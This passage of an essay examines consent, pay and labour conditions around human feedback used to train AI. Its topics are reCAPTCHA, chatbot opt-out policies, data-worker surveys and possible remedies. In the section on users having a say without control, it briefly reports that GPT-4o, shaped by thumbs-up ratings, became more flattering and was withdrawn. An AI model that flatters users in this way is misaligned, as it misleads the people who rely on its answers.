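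Labour law instead aims to protect people with little bargaining power. Most people have to sell their labour, an employer can usually manage without any one of them, and the employer's authority over them is open-ended. Jonker argues that internet users are in much the same position. Nearly all of them supply data, no platform would notice if one of them stopped, and a platform can reuse the data in ways they never considered. The law could therefore give them similar protections, even if clicking a button doesn't feel like work.

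Preference labels fit this argument well. In OpenAI's summarisation project, each doubling of the data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, a comparison added to the first 64,000 would raise accuracy by about 0.00002 points, so a single user who refuses to give feedback has almost no influence.

Unfortunately, the same figures make a strike look weak. If half of the labellers withheld their labels, the reward model would lose only about 1.1 points. A union would need nearly everyone to join, or members with skills the company couldn't find elsewhere. Jonker adds that a strike would need legal support, because otherwise a company could keep using models already trained on the strikers' data. Giving each person ownership of their data wouldn't solve the problem either, since most people would probably sign it away as readily as they accept terms of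 service.

Paying users for each rating would attract people who want the money and don't care which answer is better, so the company would have to supervise users as closely as paid labellers. This is a better objection than cost, which is often raised against paying for data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low rates, would put training at current scales out of reach for all but the richest organisations. Ratings are far cheaper. At 50 cents each, a million comparisons cost $500,000.

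### A Marxist view of reCAPTCHA

Marxist scholars disagree about whether internet users are workers. Some say users produce value without being paid, while others see a site like Google as a landlord that charges advertisers rent for access to its audience. In the *International Journal of Communication*, Avanesi and Teurlings (2022), in *“I’m Not a Robot,” or am I?*, avoid choosing between these views by comparing reCAPTCHA with the putting-out system. Under this system, which predates factories, merchants supplied raw materials to people working at home, then sold the finished goods. People who solve captchas are scattered in the same way, and Google collects their answers in one place.

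Avanesi and Teurlings contrast captchas with Facebook's "like" button, which nobody has to press. A visitor can avoid a captcha by leaving the site, but they compare this to a worker's freedom to turn down a job, which means little to someone with no other way to earn a living. They also argue that a task can be part of capitalism even if it is unpaid. Merchants and moneylenders profited from other people's production before wage labour became the norm, and Google used the free answers to improve services that earn money from advertising.

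Merchants paid home workers for each piece, so the comparison with them shows only that capitalists can do without wages, not that they can do without paying. Refusing also has different consequences, because someone who turns down every job can't pay the rent, while someone who avoids a captcha usually loses only access to a web page. The analogy is strongest when that page is the only way to apply for a job or claim a benefit.

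Newer versions of reCAPTCHA rarely ask people to do anything. Avanesi and Teurlings argue that they are valuable to Google mainly because they can recognise people across websites and devices. In its terms for the third version, Google said it wouldn't use this information for personalised advertising, but Avanesi and Teurlings reply that confirming which visitors are human supports the advertising business indirectly. This may be a good objection to tracking, but it has little to do with unpaid work and wouldn't justify paying anyone a wage.

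### What chatbot users agree to in 2026

Most consumer chatbots train on conversations unless the user objects. OpenAI says so directly in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic says it uses chats if people choose to allow it, but *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that a policy change that took effect in September 2025 allowed the company to train on chats unless users turned the setting off. Before that, users had to turn it on.

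Turning training off doesn't cover feedback at any of three leading companies:

| Company | Ordinary consumer chats | Chats the user rates after turning training off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on the entire conversation |
| Anthropic | May train on them unless the user turns the setting off | May train on the entire conversation, which it keeps for up to five years |
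| Google | May train on them while "Keep Activity" is on | May train on them if the user sends feedback |

The Google row is based on Google's privacy notice for Gemini, as reproduced by ConductAtlas. Google says human reviewers may still see some chats when the setting is off, to help protect the company, its users and the public. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's account details before using it, though a conversation can still identify the person who wrote it.

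OpenAI and Anthropic have stricter rules for business customers' data, which they don't train on by default. But Anthropic may train on a commercial customer's conversation if someone gives feedback on it with the thumbs buttons.

Suppose a user who has turned training off asks about a divorce, gets a bad answer and presses thumbs-down. The company can say that the user agreed to donate the whole conversation, because pressing the button was deliberate. But the user may only have meant to report a mistake. The policy is public, but few people read a help page before pressing a button. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of attitudes to AI development, likewise notes that platforms claim consent from users who aren't fully aware of what they have agreed to.

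Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can sometimes use personal data without consent if it has "legitimate interests" that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh. ConductAtlas, a policy tracker, argues in its analysis of OpenAI's privacy policy that legitimate interests aren't enough for chats that reveal someone's health, politics or religion, and that OpenAI needs explicit consent for them. This is an interpretation, not a court ruling, but complying with it would be difficult because people often tell chatbots such things and a company can't easily separate them from the rest.

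Better notices would be of limited help. Jonker points out that Europe's rules on cookie notices have mostly led to annoyed users who click "accept". Even people who understand the terms can't negotiate them.

### Does paying settle the matter?

Labellers who are paid may still be paid unfairly little. *TIME* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, took home less than $2 an hour. They were helping to build a safety filter, not comparing answers, but developers buy both kinds of work in the same way.

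The ethics code of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would have required higher pay. It calls for at least the minimum wage in the country of whoever collects the data, according to the checklist in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), so an American researcher would owe a Kenyan labeller $7.25 an hour. But the code applies to research, and most commercial labelling never appears in a conference paper.

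Data workers in rich countries can be poorly paid too. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

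Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. About a quarter of the workers spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay earns about $11.75 an hour overall.

These figures probably don't represent all American labellers. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with the most complaints. The sample also includes content moderators and search raters as well as people who train chatbots. Many respondents valued the work because they could do it from home around an illness or caring responsibilities. They wanted better pay and conditions more than a different job.

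Poor conditions are likely to harm the labels too. Of the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Developers who want careful judgements therefore have a selfish reason to treat labellers better, as the Skywork experiment also suggests.

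In lawsuits filed in California in 2024 and 2025, former workers at the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI alleged that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors. American contractors have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, so the classification can save a company a lot of money. But employee status doesn't guarantee good pay. In the union's survey, the median hourly wage was $20.50 for contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees.

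### Well paid, for now

Experts earn much more, but their work can be just as insecure. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), by Lora Kelley, reports that the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to help train AI, often to do the contractors' own jobs. That averages about $133 each a day, which would pay for 32 minutes of work at the $250 an hour offered to experts on one benchmark. Most of Mercor's contractors must therefore work very few hours or earn far less than the highest advertised rates.

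A lawyer who earns good money writing rubrics for legal questions may be reducing the demand for lawyers in a few years. In the union's survey, 36% of labellers thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% thought they were training it to replace other people's.

An expert who knows that their feedback may help automate their own job, and accepts a good fee, has consented and been paid, so the objection to free and underpaid feedback doesn't apply. Yet the expert's colleagues may lose their jobs too, and they were neither asked nor paid. A worried expert can't prevent this by refusing. If 1,000 specialists could do a job that needs 20 of them, the company can still fill every place after 980 have said no. Each specialist may then sensibly take the money, even if all of them would be better off if nobody did. Solving this problem would take collective bargaining or public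 policy, such as taxing the gains from automation to support people who lose work, rather than higher fees.

### A say without control

One argument for free feedback is that it gives more people a say in how AI behaves. This has some merit, because a company that used only trained labellers would hear from a small part of the public, and the PRISM experiments showed that relying on a narrow panel can produce worse results for other people.

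Users who click feedback buttons can influence a model, but they don't control how the company uses their clicks. The company decides which answers to show, how to interpret the clicks and how much weight to give them. Users of Meta's chatbot who gave an answer a heart couldn't specify whether they liked its accuracy or its cheerful goodbye. GPT-4o's users couldn't explain that a thumbs-up for a kind answer was not a request for more flattery, and only OpenAI could withdraw the resulting model.

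Paid labellers don't control the model either, though some can question the instructions. By Coyne's standard, neither Arena's voters nor people who press thumbs-up have real authority, since they don't represent the public and no company has promised to follow their choices. Their feedback is useful evidence of what some people like, which is a good reason to collect it widely, but its usefulness doesn't entitle a company to collect it without asking.

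### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Rojas-Lozano could have learned what reCAPTCHA's second word was for from a sentence beneath it. The notice has to appear where people click and name the main uses, since someone who knows their votes feed a public leaderboard hasn't agreed to their use in training a commercial product. But even with disclosure, she would still have had to type the word to open the account.

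Companies can address this directly by giving users a real chance to refuse. A captcha could let people skip any part that isn't needed for security. A chatbot could ask whether to send only the rating or the whole conversation, and keep the user's existing setting for training on their data unless they choose otherwise. Companies would lose little from refusals because each label adds so little. If a random half of users refused, the sampling error in any average would rise by about 41%, which hardly matters for a product with millions of ratings. Refusals wouldn't be random, though. People discussing an illness might refuse more often, so the company would learn less about how to answer them, but it could pay people to label such conversations instead.

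Payment makes most sense for regular work under someone else's direction. Fair pay would cover the time labellers spend waiting, reading instructions and training, as well as choosing answers. For the worker who waits eight hours a week, paying for the waiting would add $120 to a weekly wage of $435. There is little sense in paying for a captcha or an occasional thumbs-up, because the amounts would be trivial and people would have a strong incentive to click carelessly.

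Shared datasets give volunteers and public voters more in return for their work, because everyone can use the data, including researchers who couldn't afford to collect it. They also put privacy at risk. A preference label is of little use without its conversation, so publishing the labels usually means publishing what people wrote. Arena may include conversations in public research datasets and advises users to leave out sensitive information. OpenAssistant's approach is safer, since its volunteers wrote their messages knowing that the project would publish them.

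Jonker also warns that companies may collect less data if they have to pay for it and then share it with competitors. This objection is serious for expert labels, which cost $42 each, but much weaker for thumbs ratings, which cost almost nothing to collect.
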